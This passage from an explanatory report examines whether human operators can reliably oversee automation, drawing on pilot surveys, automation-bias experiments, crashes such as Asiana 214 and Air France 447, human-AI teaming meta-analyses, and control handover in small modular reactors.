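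### What self-reports can show about frequency

Survey evidence suggests that automation surprises are common but seldom harmful. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10 percent of these events put the aircraft into an undesired state. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the same survey and reported that the pilots made a median of 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one per hundred flights.

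Albano and colleagues adapted the Dutch questionnaire in 2021 for 145 pilots in Brazil, most of whom flew the Boeing 737. They reported an average of two episodes of mode confusion in the previous year. A third reported none, and one reported more than 20 but said that mode confusion happened "rarely". The pilots most often named the vertical navigation modes as the source. Most said their latest episode had not affected the flight, but 12 reported an unstable approach or a go-around.

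The two averages are close, but they measure somewhat different things, because an automation surprise need not involve mode confusion. Both also depend on pilots' memories and on who chose to answer. Albano and colleagues recruited through pilots' message groups and the website of one airline's pilot association, and pilots who remembered a striking episode may have been more willing to take part.

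Pilots also cannot report confusion they never noticed. In the Dutch survey, 89 percent of respondents said they had noticed their latest surprise themselves. None of them credited air traffic control, and neither did any of the Brazilian pilots, compared with 20 percent in the US reports. But US pilots have a reason to file when a controller catches them breaking a clearance, because a report can protect them from a penalty. The US database therefore probably overstates how often controllers notice these events, and the surveys may understate it.

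The US reports cannot be used to calculate a rate either. Trippe and Mauro's search found 234 surprises for the entire country, while the Dutch estimate implies about 3,000 a year for every 1,000 pilots. Voluntary reports are more useful for showing how surprises happen, because pilots describe what they did, what the aircraft did and how they recovered.

Self-reports are also weak evidence about causes. De Boer and Dekker asked whether surprises result from complacency or from not knowing how the automation works in a particular situation. Of the 180 Dutch pilots who reported a surprise, 38 (about 21 percent) listed excessive trust or complacency among the causes of the latest one, while 63 percent listed a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker interpret "malfunction" as a failure to understand the system, partly because aviation systems are so reliable. That may be right, but they did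 not check whether the aircraft had malfunctioned. Complacent pilots may also be unaware of their complacency or unwilling to admit it. Among the Brazilian pilots, by contrast, 41 cited a lack of situation or mode awareness and 27 cited a malfunction.

Accident data avoid some of these problems. According to Avi-Go's news summary *Automation Surprise*, the FAA's 2013 report on flight path management found that automation surprise was a factor in 23 percent of the accidents and 45 percent of the incidents it covered, and that 27 percent of the accidents involved selecting the wrong mode. The same report attributes more than 40 percent of accidents between 2001 and 2007 partly to inadequate knowledge of the automation, according to *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024).

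Surprise appears to play a part in 23 percent of accidents but to occur on only about 1 percent of flights. These figures support the view that surprises contribute to accidents, but they don't show how much safer flying would be without them. They aren't directly comparable, because investigators may spend months reconstructing an accident flight, while a pilot filling in a questionnaire recalls only what seemed worth remembering. Accident flights also tend to involve bad weather, late changes or heavy workload, any of which could cause both the surprise and the accident.

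### Whether pilots can explain what their automation did

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested airline pilots' understanding by giving them written descriptions of surprises in which the automation had worked as designed and asking what had caused each one. They analysed 178 questionnaires, each covering three of five scenarios.

In one scenario, a controller assigns a new altitude and the aircraft climbs towards it. As the autopilot starts to level off, the controller assigns a lower altitude. The pilot dials it in, but the aircraft keeps climbing because the autopilot has entered "altitude capture" mode, in which it does not respond to further inputs. Only 49 percent of pilots gave consistently acceptable explanations.

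Pilots did much better when the aircraft turned too sharply towards the runway's radio beam and flew through it, with 83 percent able to explain what happened. A pilot steering by hand would overshoot for the same reasons. The pilots did worst when the explanation depended on the flight computer's internal calculations. Only 29 percent could explain why an aircraft ignored a correctly entered change of runway, and only 21 percent could explain why it missed an altitude restriction during a programmed descent.

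The scoring was fairly generous, since Mauro and colleagues accepted an accurate cause even if the pilot did not say how it produced the behaviour. But the pilots had no instruments to consult, and some scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. Pilots can also recover from an event without being able to explain it. In the US reports, pilots recovered using manual control in 45 percent of the cases where Trippe and Mauro could tell how they recovered. In the others they used some form of automation, which requires at least enough understanding to pick a mode that will work.

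More experienced pilots did not give better explanations, even though both the Dutch and the Brazilian surveys found that less experienced pilots reported more surprises. Experienced pilots may have learned which features to avoid without learning how they work. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught new pilots a set of basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job, and some pilots did not use certain features.

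### Asiana flight 214

The crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 is a hard case, because the crew's response to one surprise set up the next. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The investigation by the NTSB established this sequence:

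1. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal three-degree path, and the pilot wanted to descend faster.
2. The pilot selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so the autopilot began a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled "HOLD", in which it does not control airspeed.
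4. Neither of the two pilots at the controls, nor a third who was observing, noticed the new mode.
5. At 500 feet, the speed had fallen to the correct approach speed of 137 knots. It kept falling because the engines were still at idle.
6. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

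The autopilot and autothrottle worked as designed throughout. The pilot noticed the unwanted climb and reacted quickly, as operators must if they are to serve as a safeguard. Disconnecting the autopilot was a reasonable response, but the pilot did not know how moving the thrust levers would affect the autothrottle.

Avi-Go links the crash partly to the crew's mistaken expectation that the autothrottle would maintain a safe airspeed. The expectation had some basis, because the 777's autothrottle can engage by itself when the aircraft gets too slow, but not in HOLD mode.

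The airspeed was on the display in front of both pilots, and anyone watching it could have added power without knowing anything about HOLD. The NTSB included poor monitoring of airspeed in its finding of probable cause. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot and the inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Mode confusion probably contributed to the poor monitoring, because a pilot who believes that the autothrottle is protecting the speed has less reason to check it.

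### Learning by exploring

Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn, for each mode, what it controls, where its data come from, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches that target. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested a way of teaching this by training 45 private and commercial pilots, none qualified on an airliner, in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft.

All the pilots had two hours of training that included the same five failures. Before each failure, a control group heard what would go wrong and how to respond. A second group had to work out the problem and the response without help, and a third did so with two scripted hints, such as a suggestion to look at the information on the other screen. All three groups then learned the answer and flew the scenario again.

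One failure was a blocked pitot tube, the sensor that measures air pressure for the airspeed reading. The autopilot's flight level change mode then stops working properly because it uses airspeed, but vertical speed mode remains available because it doesn't. A pilot who knows this can keep using part of the automation, while one who has memorised only a checklist may not see which parts are still reliable.

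In a test with six failures, four of them new, the group that explored with hints diagnosed 74 percent correctly, compared with 51 percent for the group that explored without hints and 49 percent for the control group. Both exploring groups took about two minutes on average to find the best working mode, and the control group took about two and a half, but only the difference between the group without hints and the control group was statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how many problems they solved in the time allowed.

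The groups also did about equally well on a multiple-choice test of how the autopilot works. Olson uses the term *inert knowledge* for facts that pilots have learned but cannot apply when they need them. Guided exploration seems to have helped pilots apply such knowledge. The pilots were tested immediately after training, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown. They also knew they were there to deal with failures. The crews at Strasbourg and San Francisco had no such warning and no broken sensor to find.

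### One crew, several reactors

Control systems in nuclear plants have modes too, and new designs may give operators more of them to track. A *small modular reactor* is a low-power reactor built in a factory, and developers often plan to run several from one control room. One unit might be at full power while another is starting up and a third is shut down for refuelling.

Suppose the controller on unit 2 adjusts power to follow grid demand, while the controller on unit 3 holds whatever level the operator sets. An operator who thinks both controllers hold the set level sets each unit to 80 percent. Unit 3 stays there, but unit 2's power soon changes with demand. The operator may conclude that unit 2's controller is faulty and start responding to a malfunction that does not exist. As in the A320 problem, the same input has different effects depending on a mode that the operator has misjudged.

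Making the units identical would give operators less behaviour to learn and remember, but fewer cues about which unit they were looking at.

The evidence for nuclear power is much thinner than for aviation. The American Nuclear Society's programme for a June 2025 conference (ANS, 2025) includes a paper by Pavao, Oishi and Endres de Oliveira on mode confusion in plants with several small reactors. Another paper in the same session is about how differences between reactor designs affect human performance.

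Reactor crews usually have more time than pilots, so a misunderstanding that would destroy an aircraft in 47 seconds might do no harm in a control room. But pilots mostly discover mode confusion when the aircraft does something unexpected. If reactor operators depend on the same kind of clue, they will also take longer to discover their mistake because the process is slower, and they may be attending to another unit when the clue appears.

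## Automation bias: following a wrong recommendation

After an operator notices a problem, the machine may recommend a response. The safeguard argument's third premise is that the operator will disagree when that recommendation is wrong.

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so following it when it is wrong. It can lead to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, an operator acts on false advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire message. In an *omission error*, an operator fails to act because the machine gave no advice, as when a pilot misses a real fire because no message appeared.

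Omission errors look much like the missed failures that researchers attribute to complacency. They differ mainly in the task: in studies of complacency, people supervise automation that is doing a job, while in studies of automation bias, they make decisions with advice from an automated aid. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that both problems come from how people allocate attention. In their model, an operator who trusts the automation too much pays less attention to other sources of information. This habit grows stronger as long as nothing goes visibly wrong, an effect they call "learned carelessness".

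De Boer and Dekker dispute this model in *Models of Automation Surprise*. The model implies that a single contradiction can sharply reduce an operator's trust, but 59 percent of the Dutch pilots who reported an automation surprise said their trust had not changed, and only 9 percent reported a large drop. This is weak evidence against the model because many surprises start with a pilot's own wrong entry, which is no reason to trust the machine less. The survey also leaves out any bad advice that pilots followed without realising it was bad.

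### The false engine-fire message

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues ran experiments on automation bias. In one, the engine display falsely reported a fire while airline pilots were flying a simulator. Aviation Today (2000) reports that the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

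The pilots therefore knew a sensible rule but did not follow it, and they may not have realised this. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who recalls a second sign of fire will believe they followed the rule, so investigators who interview a crew after an incident may hear about checks that never happened.

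The pilots' response to the false message does not show how they would have behaved with less automation. In another team's study, according to Aviation Today, 75 percent of crews with "auto-sensing equipment" shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists.

### With and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a more controlled comparison. Eighty students used a simple flight simulation on a PC. Each handled 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, while keeping a target centred with a joystick. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

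Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. When the aid gave wrong instructions, the students using it followed them 65 percent of the time.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided group. The aid was right on 88. The students caught between five and six of its 12 errors, but they also went wrong on about five of the 88 events where it was right. As a safeguard, they added less than one correct response per 100 to what they would have scored by always following the aid.

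### Second crew members, training and accountability

Skitka also tested whether a second crew member helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as monitor, and only the pilots could respond to events, so the experiment may understate what a well-organised crew can do. Professional crews in a parallel NASA simulation also showed automation bias, but that study included no pilots flying alone for comparison.

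Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. But students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. This teaching did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because there was no instruction to remind them to check.

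Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also made pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a post hoc analysis, and it may simply mean that careful pilots also feel responsible, so an airline can't assume that adding a reporting requirement would bring the same benefit.

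### Failing to check, or checking and deferring

Someone who follows bad advice from a computer may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 200 students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant. In each one, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and the students knew how reliable each source was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, where the two sources pointed to different engines, most students followed whichever source was more reliable.

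Skitka concludes that people in the simulator experiments followed bad advice mainly because they had not checked the gauges. If that is right, the third premise often fails for the same reason as the first. The operator would be willing to disagree but has not seen the readings that contradict the advice.

The nuclear scenario showed a different bias. Students played a shift supervisor who had to decide whether to order an emergency shutdown when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating. In a little over two-thirds of cases, they chose whichever source favoured a shutdown. The preference was stronger when failing to act could release harmful radioactivity. A supervisor with this bias would tend to overrule a computer that wrongly reported that all was well, but also to follow one that wrongly called for a shutdown.

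These students had no other work to do, and the scenario showed them the conflicting evidence directly. Real crews have to find such evidence and may misread it, as the nine Boeing 747 pilots misread the mode label.

### How researchers score reliance

Researchers who study reliance on AI sort decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it:

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
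|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

An operator who becomes more suspicious will usually override more recommendations, both right and wrong. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 950 are right. One operator overrides 40 percent of the wrong recommendations and 2 percent of the right ones. A more suspicious operator overrides 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones.

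| | Trusting operator | Suspicious operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 50) | 20 | 40 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 950) | 19 | 95 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 951 | 895 |

The suspicious operator catches twice as many of the AI's errors but makes 56 fewer correct decisions, because the AI gives far more right recommendations than wrong ones and the operator overrides some of the right ones by mistake. An operator improves on an AI that is right with probability p only if the operator is more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. This threshold is 19 for an AI that is right 95 percent of the time and 99 for one that is right 99 percent of the time. The trusting operator's ratio is 20 and the suspicious operator's is 8.

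*Beyond Recommender* (2024) showed experimentally that when an AI played devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer, people over-relied on it less but under-relied on it more.

Total accuracy is a poor measure of a safeguard, however, because it counts all errors equally. The trusting operator lets through 30 wrong recommendations. The suspicious operator lets through only ten but makes 76 more mistaken overrides. If following a wrong recommendation does more than 3.8 times as much harm as overriding a right one, the suspicious operator is the better choice. This could easily be true when a mistaken override shuts down a reactor unnecessarily and following a wrong recommendation damages the core. It is less clear when overriding the machine could cause an accident.

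*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the related point that someone who accepts every recommendation from an accurate AI will perform well without relying on it appropriately. In the example, such a person would make 950 correct decisions, almost as many as the trusting operator, but would catch no errors.

How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they choose when to follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They will be right every time if they override only wrong recommendations, but only a third of the time if they override only correct ones.

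Many experiments ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's and see whether they switch. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the two answers agree, since the person might have reached the same decision without help. This method does not suit operators who see the machine's diagnosis before forming their own, as the pilots with the false fire message did. To measure automation bias in such cases, experimenters have to deliberately give operators wrong advice and see whether they follow it.

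### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of many others. It covers 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

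People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as an operator does when accepting or rejecting a recommendation. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One team's experiments show both patterns with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time:

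| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. This is a hypothesis, since the meta-analysis did not measure how people made that judgement. If it is correct, operators will tend to become less useful for checking AI advice as the AI outperforms them.

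The same team has since had AI agents repeat the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The loss looks larger than before, but the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so this is not evidence that people have become worse at working with AI.

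Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but the 2026 analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The safeguard argument also relies on a different arrangement, in which the operator checks the machine's finished decision.

Both meta-analyses measure performance across all the cases in an experiment, so a crew that prevented one disaster and made several harmless mistakes could score badly. The results are a reason to doubt that adding a person necessarily improves decisions, but they don't measure trained crews' ability to catch rare, dangerous errors.

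### Whether expertise protects against bad advice

Experts may resist bad advice better than the participants in many AI experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that did find bias had recruited online workers, who are often in a hurry and had no stake in the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work.

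But expertise does not remove the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, a net loss of nine correct classifications.

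The study reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent (38 of 560 assessments). Those 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the AI wrongly contradicted an expert's correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants tended to defer more to a wrong AI when the stakes were higher. Participants who took longer to decide were better at sticking to a correct answer, but they also rejected more correct advice. Nearly all of the airline pilots acted on the false fire message, even though they were experts facing a potentially serious emergency.

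Language models could soon give operators this kind of advice in conversation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a language-model assistant with a graphical dashboard for industrial decisions and asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each in future. It did not measure whether they accepted or rejected individual recommendations. Stated intentions are a poor substitute, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine said they would want more evidence before shutting one down.

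## Taking over in time

An operator who recognises a fault and is willing to override the machine can still act too late. The pilot Wiener and Curry describe only just pulled out of the autopilot's sudden dive.

A takeover has four stages. The operator detects that something is wrong, diagnoses it, decides what to do and carries out the action. The takeover succeeds only if:

detection time + diagnosis time + decision time + execution time < time available

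The time available runs from the start of the fault until no action can prevent the harm. The operator must detect the fault, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out within that time, so a delay in detection can use up all of it. Suppose a fault becomes unrecoverable after 60 seconds, and a pilot needs 20 seconds for the three stages after detection. If a warning sounds at once, the pilot has 40 seconds to spare. But the airline pilots who met simulated icing on autopilot took 78 seconds on average to notice it, which would be too late to recover from this fault.

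Pilots usually have seconds to minutes to take over. The A320 near Strasbourg hit the ground about 47 seconds into its steep descent. Reactor operators often have many minutes or more, because large volumes of water take a long time to heat up or drain away. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, when the crew did not properly complete a switch of the control rods from automatic to manual and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds. Extra time also does little for a crew that has misdiagnosed the problem. The operators at Three Mile Island throttled back the emergency cooling because they had misread the state of the plant, not because they had only seconds to act.

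### Startle and surprise

The startle reflex comes within about a tenth of a second and makes people blink, raise their shoulders and bend their elbows, according to *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026). If the threat persists, a longer stress response follows, with a faster heartbeat and rapid breathing. Surprise is the reaction to a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues) notes that surprise lasts longer than startle. Surprise can also occur without startle when something goes wrong slowly. A surprised pilot may have to find a new explanation for events before choosing what to do.

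In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of surprise by putting 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice. The pilots had just practised stall recoveries in the moving simulator. In each test, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator covertly trimmed the nose up. In one test, the experimenters had told the pilots to expect a stall. In the other, the pilots believed the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions, and they were answering a question about motion sickness that drew their eyes away from the instruments.

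Pilots first responded after 2.0 seconds on average when they expected the stall and after 4.1 seconds when they did not. They also followed the recovery procedure less well:

| Recovery step | Pilots who did it, stall expected (of 20) | Pilots who did it, stall unexpected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose before any strong roll or rudder input | 16 | 6 |
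| Lowered the nose enough to stop the stall warning and keep it from returning | 10 | 5 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 | 3 |

All the pilots recovered both times, and on average they lost less than 200 feet more altitude in the unexpected stall. The two-second delay is therefore less worrying than the change in what pilots did, especially as some of the delay was probably the time it took to look back at the instruments. Airline pilots may do worse on real flights, when they have not practised stalls a few minutes earlier. The pilots also reported no significant increase in anxiety, and a real stall with passengers on board would presumably be more frightening.

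Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Their 26 pilots flew eight short flights in a simulated light aircraft while listening to spoken numbers and clicking a button to show whether each was odd or even. Slower answers indicated that a pilot had less attention to spare. Each additional point on a five-point startle scale slowed the answers by 49 milliseconds, so moving from the lowest rating to the highest would add about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no significant effect of its own, although Chen and colleagues suggest that the events in their flights may have been too easy to explain.

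The work of flying seems to have slowed pilots' answers on the number task more than startle or surprise did. An engine failure slowed the answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for both. Pilots rated a lightning strike the most startling event, but its effect soon passed. When a failure required them to fly by hand, they were still answering slowly when the task ended 28 seconds later.

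The European Union's MAN4GEN project gave airline crews a more confusing problem. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Startle Update*, reports preliminary results from simulators of the Boeing 747 and Airbus A320. In the 747 version, a crew low on fuel abandoned a landing because of the weather, then found that the autopilot would not turn the aircraft to a new heading. When they switched it off to turn by hand, the aircraft hit birds. One engine failed and two others began to surge, making a strange noise that stopped if the crew reduced power.

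Two-thirds of the 747 crews used the procedure for several failed engines instead of the one for surging engines. More than half returned to the runway they had just abandoned, although the wind had shifted and they would land with a tailwind. Only three of the eight A320 crews stabilised their engines, and some crews forgot the landing checklist. Every crew landed, but Sunjoo Advani, an engineer on the project, had expected the scenario to be "a piece of cake". Since no crews flew it with advance warning, it is unclear how many of these mistakes came from surprise and how many from an unfamiliar problem. But the crews could still fly the aircraft, and their mistakes were mostly in diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do.

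### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left for a rest eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, reconstructs what happened next using data from the flight recorders, which search teams recovered 23 months later.

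Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds dropped and no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. The flight computers also switched to fallback control rules that would not prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

The pilots took over an aircraft that was already rolling to the right in a gust. Its roll control was more sensitive than they were used to, and its thrust was slightly too low for level flight. At that altitude, the margin between normal cruise and a stall is small. The ice that caused the automation to stop also left the pilots without reliable speed readings.

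| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
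| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the fault display did not show this. It listed consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. An alert tone sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes indicated a climb.

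Within ten seconds of the pilots' first exchange about the lost speed readings, the nose was pitched up by as much as 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and slowed down. BEA attributes the first pull on the stick largely to startle, but could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling. The other pilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend, but the pilot flying did not lower the nose enough. When the continuous stall warning began, the pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled up again, possibly believing the aircraft was going too fast. Neither pilot mentioned a stall.

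The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings they needed to detect a stall as invalid, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

The crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. BEA thought that after about two minutes, only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered. The crew had so little time because of the climb, not the ice. In BEA's simulation of the first 49 seconds with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. On the actual flight, every speed display was correct again, at least for a while, within about 70 seconds of the disconnection.

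BEA compared the flight with 13 others in which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected by itself and the aircraft stayed within safe flying limits. None of the crews appears to have carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the automation and hold a set pitch and thrust. Four did not identify the problem. They stayed safe because they kept the aircraft in a cruise attitude or descended. BEA included only incidents for which it had enough data, so the sample doesn't give a survival rate, but it shows that a crew could survive this failure without diagnosing it.

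On flight 447, the pilot flying acted before anyone had made a diagnosis, so the four stages did not happen in order. Pilots were expected to act first, stabilising the aircraft immediately and then identifying the failure. The aircraft's safety classification of lost airspeed also relied on this assumption. BEA points out that a single moment of confusion can defeat both steps, because each is harder when the other has not been done.

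### Lost skills and skills never learned

BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in hand-flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised that procedure in a simulator a few months before, but at low altitude and without the many messages they received over the Atlantic. Bainbridge's argument that manual skill fades without use is one explanation for the crew's handling of the aircraft, but in this case the pilots seem never to have learned the skill they needed. More hours of ordinary hand-flying near airports might not have taught it to them.

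Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well pilots had retained skills they once learned. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off the automation in steps, until the pilots had to fly by hand from basic instrument readings, without a flight director. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the required speed, altitude or course.

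*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work" and that problems with it were more worrying. The researchers think that retaining these skills may depend on how actively pilots stay involved while the automation flies.

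This partly contradicts Bainbridge but supports the wider concern, because an operator who takes over after a failure needs to work out what is happening before precise handling is useful. The study had 16 pilots and relied only on their own accounts of how much they had practised, so it cannot show how quickly these skills fade.

Comparable measurements for reactor operators are hard to find. Their job involves little hand-eye control and a lot of reasoning about what the plant is doing. If the same pattern holds, automation would weaken the skills that make up most of the job, although regular simulator training may offset the loss.

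### Safe transfer as a criterion for reactors

Mascherona and colleagues at the engineering firm Mott MacDonald expect AI to take on more control of reactors while people remain able to intervene. They argue that the essential criterion for high automation is assurance that control can pass between the AI and the human, in either direction, with acceptable risk.

Mascherona and colleagues distinguish five levels of automation. People make the decisions at levels 1 and 2, with computer support at level 2. At level 3, the human and the machine share control, and the human can override the machine when a predefined trigger appears, such as a breached safety margin. At level 4, the machine controls the process under human supervision. At level 5, it runs the process alone, which they rule out for nuclear plants. The criterion therefore applies to levels 3 and 4.

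To meet it, a developer would first identify what could make a transfer go wrong, then apply established good practice to those causes and add safety margins for causes nobody has thought of. If necessary, the developer would also calculate whether the remaining risk is within numerical limits. Mascherona and colleagues took the first step for a generic plant. For example, the machine might request a takeover too late, or stop monitoring the process before the operator has finished taking over. The operator might fail to complete the transfer, as at Arkansas Nuclear One, or take control without knowing the current state of the plant.

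The analysis identifies ways a transfer can fail, but it does not measure how often they happen or how long a safe transfer takes. Those numbers matter most when the operator was not following the process beforehand. Suppose a level 4 system has run a reactor uneventfully for hours, then meets conditions it cannot handle and requests a takeover. Even if the operator accepts within seconds, the transfer might not be safe, because the operator might not know what went wrong. On flight 447, one pilot took the controls immediately and the other acknowledged it, but neither knew why the autopilot had disconnected.

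Mascherona and colleagues count an unprepared takeover as unsafe, so their criterion should require enough time for the operator to catch up. The operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves at least 15 minutes before a shift. If an operator who had lost track of the reactor's state needed that long, something else would have to keep the reactor safe in the meantime. The AI could do this if it detected early enough that it was reaching its limits, and in many cases an automatic shutdown could too. Keeping the operator involved, for instance by handing tasks back at intervals as in adaptive automation, might shorten the time needed to catch up.

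None of this helps if the AI fails abruptly or does not recognise that it is failing. The operator gets no advance request and has to detect the fault as it develops, while also catching up on the state of the plant. If power rises as fast as it did at Arkansas Nuclear One, an operator who needs 15 minutes is more than 14 minutes too late, and the reactor depends on its automatic protection.

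## What counts as an automation failure, and whether more automation makes it harder to handle

The argument for human operators as a safeguard starts from the fact that automation sometimes fails. Narrowly defined, an *automation failure* is a malfunction of the automatic system itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. More broadly, it is any case where the automation and its sensors, plant and users together produce an unsafe result.

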